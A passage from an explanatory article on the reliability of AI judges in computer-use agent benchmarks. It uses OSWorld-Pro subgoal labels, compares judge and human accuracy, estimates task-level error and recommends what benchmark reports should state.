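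A single verdict for each run also hides how far the agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 Linux tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, most of which an agent can attempt only after completing the earlier ones. For every step in a set of recorded runs, people labelled which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Producing these 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours.

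The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judge the same runs. A second group of people, the reviewers, had labelled the runs independently, and their labels provide a human standard for comparison. The step scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels.

| | Judge | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Step: which subgoal it targets | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Step: whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9% | 91.6% |
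| Step: whether it makes progress | 74.7% | 94.1% |
| Step: whether it completes the subgoal | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Subgoals with the correct final status | 94.1% | 95.6% |

The judge was nearly as good as the reviewers at recognizing completed subgoals but much worse at recognizing impossible ones, a weakness that an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. It called a subgoal infeasible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people. More reasoning generally made this weakness worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, since a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu.

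The main score of the benchmark is stricter than any of these measures, because it counts a task only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. If errors on subgoals were independent, a judge that is right about 94.1% of them would get all the subgoals in an average task right only

0.941^9.2 ≈ 57%

of the time. For the human reviewers, the figure would be 66%. Errors probably cluster in a few difficult runs, and a mistake about one subgoal doesn't matter if the agent clearly failed another, so the real accuracy for whole tasks is likely higher. But Wang and colleagues do not report it, although their ranking depends on it.

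The top scores are close. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 77.7% of the tasks, and five other models scored between 74.4% and 76.7%. With 305 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points even if the judge makes no mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that serves as the judge, scored 74.8%, behind four Claude models. This is weak evidence that the judge does not favour itself, although Wang and colleagues find it reassuring. A model can rank fifth and still have an inflated score. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of feasible subgoals completed, and the three GPT-5.6 models ranked highest, at about 93% each. These models may be good at completing subgoals, but only human labels on runs by both model families could rule out a bias.

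### What a benchmark report should state

A report should state both of the judge's error rates that appear in the formula for q, because readers can't interpret a success rate using only the judge's accuracy. It should also give the numbers of successful and failed runs used to estimate those rates. The runs should come from the agents being compared, or at least from agents of similar ability, since a judge's error rates can differ between agents and tasks.

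The false positive rate should also be broken down by type of failure. If m is the share of near misses among an agent's failures,

FPR = m × (rate on near misses) + (1 − m) × (rate on other failures).

Listing the two rates separately lets a reader estimate what would happen if a better agent had a larger m. The estimate requires a reasonable number of near misses, because a judge that accepts 5 out of 50 could have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Estimating m also requires examining why runs failed. Dong and colleagues did this for 122 genuine failures in their audit and found that errors in planning and in checking results were more common than misplaced clicks.

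The most useful addition is a human check of the agent's accepted runs. Dong and colleagues' audit covered only rejected runs, so it could not find any false positives. If people review random samples of both accepted and rejected runs, and find that a share a of the accepted runs and a share r of the rejected runs succeeded, the true success rate is

p = q × a + (1 − q) × r.

This estimate does not depend on error rates measured on another agent. For the agent in the first table with a reported rate of 40%, reviewers would find that about 67% of the accepted runs and 22% of the rejected ones had succeeded, which gives 0.40 × 0.67 + 0.60 × 0.22 = 40%. The estimate would match the reported score even though the judge was wrong about roughly 33% of the runs it accepted and 22% of those it rejected. With 100 runs from each group, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage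 points. AgentHorizon's reviewers needed 15 minutes to check a recording for the type of failure, and at that rate the 200 runs would take 50 hours for each agent.

A smaller budget is best spent on reviewing the accepted runs, because they include the near misses that the judge wrongly accepted. The product q × a is then a lower bound on the true success rate, which is 27% here. Reviewers should check each requirement of the instruction separately, since people also overlook small errors when they judge a run as a whole.
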